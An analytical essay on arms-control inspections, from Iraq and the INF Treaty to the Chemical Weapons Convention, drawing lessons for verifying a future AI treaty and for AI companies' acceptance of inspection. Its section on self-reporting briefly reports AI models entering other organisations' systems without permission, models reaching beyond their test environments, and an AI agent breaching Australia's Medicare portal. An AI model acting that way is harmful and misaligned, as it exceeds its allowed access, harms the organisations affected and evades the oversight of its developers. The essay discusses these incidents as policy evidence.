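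The gap between the minimum and the maximum depends partly on the weapon. A ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a nuclear bomb, is fairly easy to monitor because production is slow and takes place at a few large plants. Making bombs from material a state already has is quick, needs little space and could happen at many military bases. Inspectors would have to see far more of those bases, including everything else on them.

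The gap also depends on the country. A state with a free press, where civilian firms run the relevant sites, has fewer secrets to lose than one where the army both runs those sites and protects the government from its own people.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

Iraq was in the second position after the Gulf War. According to the Arms Control Association, UN Security Council Resolution 687 linked the lifting of sanctions to Iraq's disarmament and placed the burden of proof on Iraq. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the IAEA were to check Iraq's declarations. They removed most of Iraq's prohibited weapons capability even without its full cooperation, as a speaker noted in the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*.

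Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman explain why it had failed to convince Washington of this. American intelligence could not confirm it alone, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Investigators discovered the hidden parts only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002, America's belief that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Since Iraq was good at concealment, a lack of evidence seemed to prove little.

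Inspectors therefore needed to go nearly everywhere, including Saddam's many palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam also lived in them, and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so questioning its staff could have revealed how to get past his guards.

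Saddam's fears had a basis in fact. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved palaces or the security service. Most senior Americans took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might simply be afraid for his regime.

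Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. The first claim is more plausible than the second, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have kept up its pressure on a disarmed Iraq, and Saddam had good reason to expect that it would. Coe and Vaynman also point out that American investigators searched the country thoroughly at modest cost after the invasion. But these investigators had the backing of an occupying army, so their success is little evidence of what a sovereign Iraq could safely have allowed.

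### Limits that rivals could check from outside

Governments can avoid the trade-off by limiting only what they can already see. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' large warships without any inspections. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about any new one.

The same governments failed to limit their armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and conscription let a country expand its army rapidly, so only inspectors could have distinguished preparation for war from ordinary civilian activity. Such inspections had worked in defeated Germany. But Britain would not accept them at home because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".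 If the French had seen how little Britain had, they would have doubted its promise to defend them against Germany. Inspections can therefore be dangerous because of what they reveal to allies, as well as to rivals.

Satellites later gave the superpowers a similar solution. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of long-range missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix to their paper that American officials didn't want Soviet inspectors in American missile plants either. By 1972 the two governments could watch each other from space. To verify SALT I, their first agreement limiting long-range missiles, they relied only on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. American satellites could reliably detect launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the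 negotiators limited silos and submarines.

The two sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide prohibited activities from them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*. This modest cooperation didn't require either side to admit foreign inspectors. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated for President Nixon, once testified that he would choose national technical means over on-site inspections because inspections could produce ambiguous results.

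Satellites improved between 1964 and 1972, but two other changes also made SALT I easier. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in an American lead in numbers, which gave Moscow another reason to refuse, and that lead had gone by 1972. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that military missiles and civilian space rockets looked much alike in the early 1960s and used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres, so American analysts could tell them apart even without better cameras. A comparison of just two negotiations cannot separate the effects of these three changes.

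### The INF inspections

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at almost any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would study its other weapons.

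American officials later realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington came to call the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have opened even the factory that made the cereal to inspectors. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

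Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections during the second round, from 1985 to 1987. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians outvoted him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the old resistance had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Moscow later offered access to the inside of missile factories, which was more than Washington wanted. The final treaty put inspectors at the gates of one factory on each side.

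The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union declared missiles at 130 sites and the United States at 31, and over 60 days that summer American teams carried out 114 inspections to check these declarations and Soviet teams 31. Inspectors later watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed and made short-notice visits. When inspections ended in 2001, the United States had conducted 851 and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, 540, according to the Acronym Institute.

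The inspectors' job was only to monitor. An official of the American inspection agency explained in the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s* that he recorded his findings and sent them to Washington, where others decided whether the Soviet Union was complying.

The most difficult site was Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Its missile factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history, explains that the two missiles were hard to tell apart because they had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

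Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its exits day and night. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. They measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and they could use an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the length and diameter of the missile in its canister. Eight times a year they could pick a canister and look inside it. This let them check for the banned missile while learning little about the permitted one.

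Soviet inspectors had a similar post in Magna, Utah, outside a private plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The plant was still working, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The inspectors could check those large enough to carry the missile's first stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the head of the American inspection agency said escorts would accompany the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

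The Soviet hosts at Votkinsk were just as careful. In a letter included in the history on the Federation of American Scientists website, a nurse who worked there in the early 1990s wrote that the 30 Americans lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a full day ahead for permission to leave. According to the same history, the Soviets refused X-rays in March 1990 because they objected to the storage of the magnetic tapes, the operating procedures and X-ray safety. They did open one canister so the Americans could look inside. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes, and CargoScan was in use by the end of the month.

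Russian officials later complained that the machine's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. The difference mattered because the two governments had made inspection acceptable by limiting exactly what each side could see.

### Testing the assumptions

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring can miss a violation but never gives a false alarm. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results in substance, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state might be punished for a violation it had not committed.

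Suppose that, in the first numerical example, an honest state has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm each month and any alarm ends the deal. Honesty then no longer guarantees the reward, and the minimum required chance of detecting a cheater rises from 16% to at least 21%. The deal would also last only 20 months on average, which makes it worth less to both sides. The superpowers avoided this at Votkinsk by treating an alarm as a question to resolve through a joint commission in Geneva. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an agreement of December 1989 clarified many of the procedures at the two factory gates.

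The model also assumes that each government knows how much openness would endanger the other. This assumption failed badly in Iraq. The Americans did not understand how much Saddam feared for his life, so they took his refusals as a sign of guilt when he was protecting himself. Better sensors could not have prevented this mistake. The model is therefore somewhat too optimistic, since two governments can miss a workable deal because one misjudges the other's fears.

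The assumption that monitoring costs nothing is less of a problem. *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (Congressional Budget Office, 1990) estimated that verifying and complying with five agreements then under negotiation would cost the United States between $0.6 billion and $3 billion to set up, plus annual costs. One estimate puts American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to the mid-1990s at no less than $5.5 trillion, more than a thousand times as much. A government's main concern about inspection is that it could reveal secrets.

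### Domestic opponents and hostile rivals

Many earlier scholars, including Krass, saw domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. Without the trade-off, a government could adopt whatever level of monitoring its most sceptical faction wanted.

That works only if the sceptics would accept a treaty at some level of monitoring. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the design of inspections matters only once governments are willing to bargain. He finds it hard to imagine an American arms control agreement that no significant faction in Congress would oppose. Some offers of inspection have also been insincere. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe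 for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad.

Their account of the INF talks also gives domestic politics a larger role than their theory does. The inspections threatened to embarrass Soviet generals more than they threatened the country with defeat, and they gave Mikhail Gorbachev a better view of his own military. Soviet factories had much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, and the change came when different people decided which were worth keeping. The trade-off still explains what the negotiators argued about, but domestic politics helped determine how severe it seemed. In Washington, the treaty eventually won broad support, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

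A more basic objection is that hostile governments have no common goal to verify. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants stability while Russia and China want to overturn the existing order and are building up their militaries to do so. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. He also points to the record of cheating, which Schneider (2026), in *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty*, describes as "numerous and consistent" over forty years.

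Coe and Vaynman's model requires much less agreement than Trachtenberg supposes. The states may want opposite things, as long as both would rather reach the likely outcome of an arms race without paying for the race. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that states often negotiate without trusting each other to comply. The United States negotiated the INF Treaty while accusing the Soviet Union of violating two earlier agreements. One alleged violation was the SS-25 missile, which American inspectors later watched leaving Votkinsk.

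Even so, Trachtenberg has a point about the concessions required. In the model, the verifying party offers the other state a better settlement of their dispute in return for restraint. Weisiger gives the example of a Russia that asks for help towards victory in Ukraine in return for limits on its weapons. An American president might refuse even if inspectors could verify the limits perfectly. A treaty can thus fail because the rivals want incompatible things, though the INF Treaty is evidence that hostility alone does not make one impossible.

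### Opening in stages

Governments can open up gradually. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection as early as 1959, in the treaty that keeps Antarctica free of weapons, because it had nothing of military value there for inspectors to see. That same year it suggested to the United Nations that inspections should become more intrusive as disarmament proceeded, so that a country would reveal its bases only when they held less worth attacking. Nothing came of the proposal at the time.

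The INF Treaty also had stages, but its inspections were most intense at the start, when the two sides had to confirm their declarations and destroy their missiles. The limit on short-notice visits then fell from 20 a year to 15 and then to 10, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Vaynman and Volpe think ending the inspections after a set period made them safer, since neither side could study the other's bases indefinitely.

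The best order of inspections depends on the main risk. If early inspections would expose forces that a country still relies on, it makes sense to start with the least revealing sites. If the main danger is that a rival hid something before the treaty, the most thorough checks have to come first. An AI treaty would probably face both problems, because many chips are already in circulation and many of the data centres holding them also do confidential work.

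Governments accept inspections more easily when they are reciprocal. The United States had no missile that posed the same problem as the SS-25, but it let Soviet inspectors live next to a plant in Utah. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* records that officials at Votkinsk repeatedly discussed equal treatment of the two teams in the first weeks. Because each country hosted the other's inspectors, either government could respond directly if its own inspectors were treated unfairly.

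When Coe and Vaynman extend their model so that both states can arm and inspect, reciprocity gives less protection than one might expect, because a state can shut out the other's inspectors just before it attacks, and its earlier openness then does little to restrain it. But the model assumes that a state regains its secrets when it shuts inspectors out, whereas real inspectors remember what they have seen. An attacker would face a rival that also knew its weak points, so mutual inspection probably deters an attack somewhat better than the model implies. For the same reason, a government that opens up and later regrets it cannot undo the damage by sending the inspectors home.

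### Which technologies are hardest

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited missiles but not drones. Vaynman and Volpe separate two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets an inspector might come across.

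They studied 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites (2 cases). Best prospects for agreement. | Warships, aircraft, artillery (16 cases). States often relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases). States could accept intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970, motor vehicles (5 cases). Almost no agreements. |

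Nuclear technology shows why dual use need not rule out inspections. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so a treaty needs inspectors inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw some benefit in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

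Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban one such technology, weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian spacecraft. The Biological Weapons Convention, the only agreement in the dead zone, has no inspections.

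Vaynman and Volpe already knew which treaties had succeeded when they judged how distinguishable and integrated each technology was, and five cases are little evidence for declaring an entire category hopeless. Their classification still fits the historical record better than a simple division into dual-use and purely military technologies.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and they suggest regulating how states use such technologies, even though governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Negotiators may have another option, since the superpowers faced a similar problem in SALT I and solved it by counting launchers instead of missiles.

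## Getting firms to accept inspection

A government can order its army to open a missile base, but most of the data centres that an AI treaty would cover belong to companies. These companies can lobby against inspections, fight them in court or cooperate as little as the law allows. Arms control rarely faced this problem before the 1990s because it mostly limited weapons that governments owned.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 gave inspectors access to ordinary commercial factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a single chemical step turns it into mustard agent. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, the United States had roughly 20,000 chemical plants, with about a third of the world's capacity.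 Their owners had good reasons to dislike the treaty, but the large companies campaigned for it.

### How the chemical industry came round

In the 1920s the American chemical industry opposed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Some companies had made poison gas during the First World War, and they lobbied successfully against Senate approval. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By then, public anger over the use of napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam had convinced chemical companies that military work could badly damage their reputations.

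In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, began to support negotiations for a complete ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made these weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They also expected to do better by helping to write the treaty than by leaving it to the diplomats, and they knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look bad.

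In September 1989 some 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, including diplomats from the chemical weapons treaty talks and representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe promised to work with governments towards a ban. The conference also led to a permanent industry forum that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators. This was probably more useful than the promise. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American association's working group, said it had been able to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what was technically sound.

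The chemical companies even asked for wider inspections. Early plans concentrated on plants that made listed dual-use chemicals, and most of these plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the trade associations proposed that any plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients be open to random inspection. This suited the big Western producers, since each plant would rarely be inspected and their foreign competitors would share the burden. It also made the treaty harder to evade, because a government could otherwise make weapons in an ordinary plant that inspectors never visited.

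The negotiators adopted part of the proposal. The US government had supported the proposal at first but then worried about exposing sensitive military sites that made or stored the same chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted narrower rules. On this point, the American companies were more willing to accept inspections than their government.

By 1993 governments had carried out more than 200 trial inspections at their own facilities and at commercial plants. In February 1989 an American team tested the procedures at a plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, that made a chemical usable in nerve agents. A second trial followed in March 1990 at a thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore. That September, a third trial at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana tested managed access, a set of rules that let the host shield unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. These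 trials let companies find out which equipment they needed to cover while negotiators could still change the chemical weapons treaty.

The chemical industry also contributed to the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidentiality. In *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a statement for the treaty's second review conference in 2008, the International Council of Chemical Associations said no major problems had arisen with inspectors' protection of business secrets. This is fairly good evidence that the secrets were kept, because a trade association has good reason to complain about leaks. However, a company may never discover that an inspector has passed on what he saw.

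Trade rules gave companies another reason to want their governments to join the treaty. Members may not trade in the more dangerous dual-use chemicals, including thiodiglycol, with countries that stay out, so a company in a non-member country loses suppliers and customers in member countries. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that the treaty might eventually lead the United States to relax some of its export controls on trade with other members. The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, days before it took effect.

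In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment thought the industry's support for the treaty depended on careful inspection procedures. The companies' own demands suggest that this was closer to the truth than ICCA's description of the support as "full and unconditional". But the companies did not insist on perfectly equal treatment. In 2008, more than half the member states had still not passed the laws needed to carry out the treaty, and national rules on chemical mixtures differed widely. ICCA complained that these differences made more work for global companies, but it continued to support the treaty.

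### A routine plant inspection

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague treat a plant according to what it makes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, from those with almost no civilian use (Schedule 1) to those that industry uses in large quantities (Schedule 3). It also covers many plants that make other organic chemicals. UKNA, the British government office that handles inspections, gives these rules in its guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

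| Type of plant | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Frequency in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | No limit | Every 2–3 years |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before they reach the plant | 96 hours | Every 3–4 years |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours | No regular pattern |
| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours | No regular pattern |

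Suppose a British factory uses 30 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, enough to put it on the inspectors' list as a Schedule 2 plant. The company first hears of the visit by telephone. Two to four inspectors arrive, or up to six if they plan to take samples. Two officials and a scientist from the defence laboratory at Porton Down normally escort them. Managers brief the inspectors on the site, usually for about an hour, and may give them a tour before they agree on a plan together. The guide asks the company to provide lunch so that the inspectors can finish sooner.

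The inspectors look at the production line and usually ask to see control rooms, warehouses, waste treatment and disused buildings. They also visit the first-aid room, presumably because unusual antidotes would be a clue. On some visits, the plant's own staff take samples while the inspectors watch.

Most of the remaining work is accounting. The inspectors check whether the quantities in up to three years of purchase records, production logs, sales invoices and waste transfers add up. If the factory bought 30 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year, turned 27 into ink solvent, sent 1 away as waste and has 2 in its tanks, nothing is missing. If it can account for only 22 tonnes, it has to explain the other 8. Scher and Thiergart propose the same arithmetic for chip-hours.

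The company may withhold anything unrelated to the treaty. Staff can cover equipment, log off computers and remove unrelated papers. They can also let inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening all of them. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, managers of a plant with a secret catalyst could offer samples of the raw material and the finished product but not of the mixture in between. UKNA advises companies to use these methods sparingly because routine use makes inspectors suspicious. A company that hides something must still find another way to prove compliance.

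Before leaving, the inspectors write a preliminary report, in which the company can correct errors and point out sensitive information. British officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. Small errors in a company's declarations are common and have few consequences. But the inspectors record an "uncertainty" if missing records or locked doors prevent them from reaching a conclusion. This suggests to every other member that Britain may be breaking the treaty, and the British authorities can prosecute the company.

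Companies were to pay the costs of inspection themselves, and estimates of those costs varied widely. The company in the first American trial reported spending about $10,000 on 100 hours of preparation, but industry representatives doubted that this was realistic, since real inspections would involve foreigners and probably different procedures. The Pentagon put the cost at $200,000 to $500,000 for large, complex plants doing secret defence work, where staff would have to rehearse the visit and cover a lot of equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment thought these figures might be too high, partly because some expenses would occur only once and companies would get better with practice.

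Firms tolerate inspections partly because they are rare. Rare inspections are fine for reassurance but less good for catching cheats. ICCA has always regarded routine inspections as a way to build confidence "rather than for detecting violations", and thinks governments should use special inspections of suspected sites to detect violations. But the Office of Technology Assessment says routine inspections are meant to detect violations and thereby deter them.

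An AI treaty could not rely on visits this infrequent. If inspectors visited a data centre at random intervals averaging three and a half years, they would have about a 7% chance of arriving during a forbidden 90-day training run. AI companies would have to accept much more intrusion than most chemical companies have.

### Why the biological protocol failed

Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators in Geneva tried to give the Biological Weapons Convention an inspection system. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete draft in the spring of 2001. It would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft even with changes, and the talks collapsed. He argued that the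 draft would not catch cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk.

The drug industry helped to bring this about. Its American trade association, PhRMA, had lobbied for years against routine visits. Drug companies had more to fear from inspectors than most chemical companies did, because a few stolen cells of a valuable strain can be enough to grow the product, whereas someone who memorises the layout of a chemical plant still has to build one. The drug companies also saw less to gain, since nobody associated them with germ warfare the way people associated chemical companies with napalm because of the Vietnam War.

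The US government probably mattered more than the drug companies. Since Mahley rejected the draft even with changes, further concessions to the companies would not have saved it. European governments with large drug industries were willing to continue negotiating. Washington also had military secrets to protect. In September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed in The New York Times that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts. American officials considered both projects defensive, but inspectors might have asked awkward questions about them.

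Similarly, in the chemical negotiations, American diplomats often talked about protecting trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that protecting national security information was a much greater problem. A government that dislikes inspections for its own reasons may find it convenient to blame industry. The drug companies' main effect in 2001 was probably to make it politically easier for the US government to refuse the protocol. If they had campaigned for it as chemical companies had campaigned for the CWC, the government would have found it harder to reject, though it might have done so anyway.

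### Nuclear plants and equal treatment

Nuclear companies also feared spying, and they had a stronger complaint about fairness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections but exempted the five that had them. West German reactor builders would therefore have to open their plants to foreign inspectors, while their American competitors would not.

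President Lyndon Johnson tried to answer this in December 1967, before the treaty was finished. He offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear plants too, except those of direct importance to national security, and Britain soon made a similar offer. The offer made little sense as a way to detect cheating, because the United States already had thousands of bombs and no need to divert fuel from a power station. But it meant that American companies could no longer expect to escape inspection altogether.

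The gesture mattered more politically than in practice. The American agreement with the IAEA took effect only in 1980, and the agency, which has little money to spare for countries that already have nuclear weapons, has chosen few American plants to inspect. A competitor could reasonably call this unequal. Still, the gesture removed the simplest objection to the treaty, and West Germany joined in 1975.

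The IAEA dealt with the risk of spying mainly by limiting what its inspectors need to see. Under its standard agreement for NPT members, inspectors concentrate on "strategic points" where they can measure the flow of nuclear material. A government can reject individual inspectors, and it can show inspectors sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending copies to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

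If one step in a process is secret, the plant's operator can ask the agency to treat that step as a closed box. Inspectors then measure only what goes in and what comes out. If 100 kilograms of uranium enter the box and 97 leave as fuel and 3 as scrap, the inspectors don't need to know what happened inside. In practice, measurement errors mean the totals don't match exactly, but the method still lets a company keep its process secret without inspectors having to take its word about the material.

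### The White House accord

AI companies have so far accepted much weaker checks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The accord, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), asks companies to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including any risk that a model might break into computer systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor are each to check that these controls work, and a board committee is to receive the results and make sure that problems get fixed.

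The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding", and that the companies were already doing some of what it asks or had previously promised to. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, but Trump said the same day that he would never stifle AI's growth.

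The original accord also had no deadlines. The White House added some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" for their board committees to meet by the second date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

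Outside auditors could still be useful. They may find faults that a company's own staff have missed or preferred not to mention, and they will give companies some practice in showing sensitive systems to outsiders. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to its board, whereas a chemical plant cannot choose its inspectors, who report to an international agency. The Chinese government would learn little from a report that an American company had commissioned for its own directors, even if it saw one. The auditors will also be checking whether safety controls work, not whether the company has exceeded a limit on training.

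Few companies have signed. The signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both run huge data centres, or any Chinese company. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation instead. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more positive and saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation.

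### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who worked there all year could notice a forbidden training run while it was happening, without depending on a well-timed visit.

Embedded evaluators would also see far more than visitors do. The American inspectors at Votkinsk stayed for years but had to remain outside the factory, whereas an embedded evaluator would overhear conversations about unreleased models and new training methods. Evaluators on long postings, who depend on the staff for explanations and eat lunch with them every day, may also start to share the company's point of view. Rotating them regularly and having someone other than the company pay them would help prevent this. The hardest question for a treaty would be nationality, because an American company might accept an American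 evaluator and still refuse a Chinese one.

Critics say that rules like these protect incumbents. Anthropic can look after a few evaluators, but a company with 20 employees might struggle. The chemical treaty partly supports this criticism. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that the largest manufacturers would not need significantly more staff, but that the paperwork would burden small ones more. Small firms that made chemicals to order would have a particularly hard time, because they had to declare their plans for the coming year and often couldn't predict them.

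The Chemical Weapons Convention uses thresholds to reduce the burden of inspection on small firms. A plant that makes ordinary organic chemicals faces inspection only if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year. For thiodiglycol, the threshold is 10 tonnes. An AI treaty could exempt anyone who uses less than a certain amount of compute, which would spare most start-ups. But if better algorithms force governments to keep lowering the limit, smaller companies will gradually come under the rules.

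A proposal can be good even if it serves the company making it. The big chemical producers wanted inspectors to visit their foreign competitors, and those inspections made cheating harder. Governments can judge Amodei's idea by asking whether it would help catch violations and whether a small company could comply with it.

### What self-reporting misses

Without inspectors, governments depend on companies to report their own failures. AI companies do report some, including embarrassing ones. Mascellino writes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

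But a report can come too late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

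Such a delay is a problem whatever its cause. If OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, a promise to report would have made no difference. If it did know, the promise was too weak to make it report the incident promptly. A government that learned of a forbidden 90-day training run after a similar delay would have little or no time left to stop it.

The Medicare breach was also easier to discover than a treaty violation would be. It affected someone else's computers, so the victim had some chance of noticing and the company had a reason to confess first. A secret training run on a company's own chips has no outside victim who might notice it.

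Like AI companies, chemical companies report on themselves, in annual declarations that their governments and the OPCW rely on. But inspectors may later arrive and ask for the invoices. In Britain, failing to keep adequate records is an offence even if the company has done nothing else wrong. AI companies' reports would be much more convincing if somebody had the right to check them like this.

### Which conditions hold for AI

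Chemical companies found it easy to support a ban because they no longer sold what it banned. By contrast, a treaty that capped training runs would restrict AI companies' main product, and a pause in development could threaten the whole business of a company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres. The milder agreement that Daley considers, which would only require developers to declare large training runs in advance, would be much easier for them to accept. Firms' resistance is therefore likely to depend more on the treaty's limits than on its inspections.

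Direct costs should not be a serious obstacle. Even at the Pentagon's highest estimate for inspecting a chemical plant, inspecting 200 data centres once would cost $100 million, or perhaps $200 million after inflation. Rugaber and colleagues report that technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, so they could easily afford this and the higher cost of continuous monitoring.

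Equal treatment of firms is possible but does not yet exist. A treaty would need to bind both Chinese and American companies, as well as the cloud providers that have not signed the White House accord. Governments could also copy the trade rules of the chemical weapons treaty by allowing sales of advanced AI chips only to countries that accept inspection. This would work well while a few factories make nearly all such chips, but less well once countries outside the treaty can make their own.

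Protecting secrets will be harder than it was for chemicals. Model weights are like a drug company's microbes, because whoever copies them has the product. The closed-box method from nuclear plants may help, since inspectors can account for chip-hours without looking at the weights, and privacy-preserving devices could further limit what they see. But governments can't expect companies to accept these methods untested. The first American trial inspection of a chemical plant took place almost four years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. Governments could start similar trials at a few data centres now, without waiting for a treaty, and have the companies' own security staff act as inspectors and try to steal secrets.

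Data centres also share a problem with chemical industrial parks, where one manager provides services to many separate companies. ICCA warned in 2008 that such a manager may have no power to let inspectors into a tenant's part of the site. Some parks solved this with contracts that authorised the manager to file declarations and arrange access for all tenants. Cloud providers could put the same clause in their customer agreements, although customers in other countries might switch providers.

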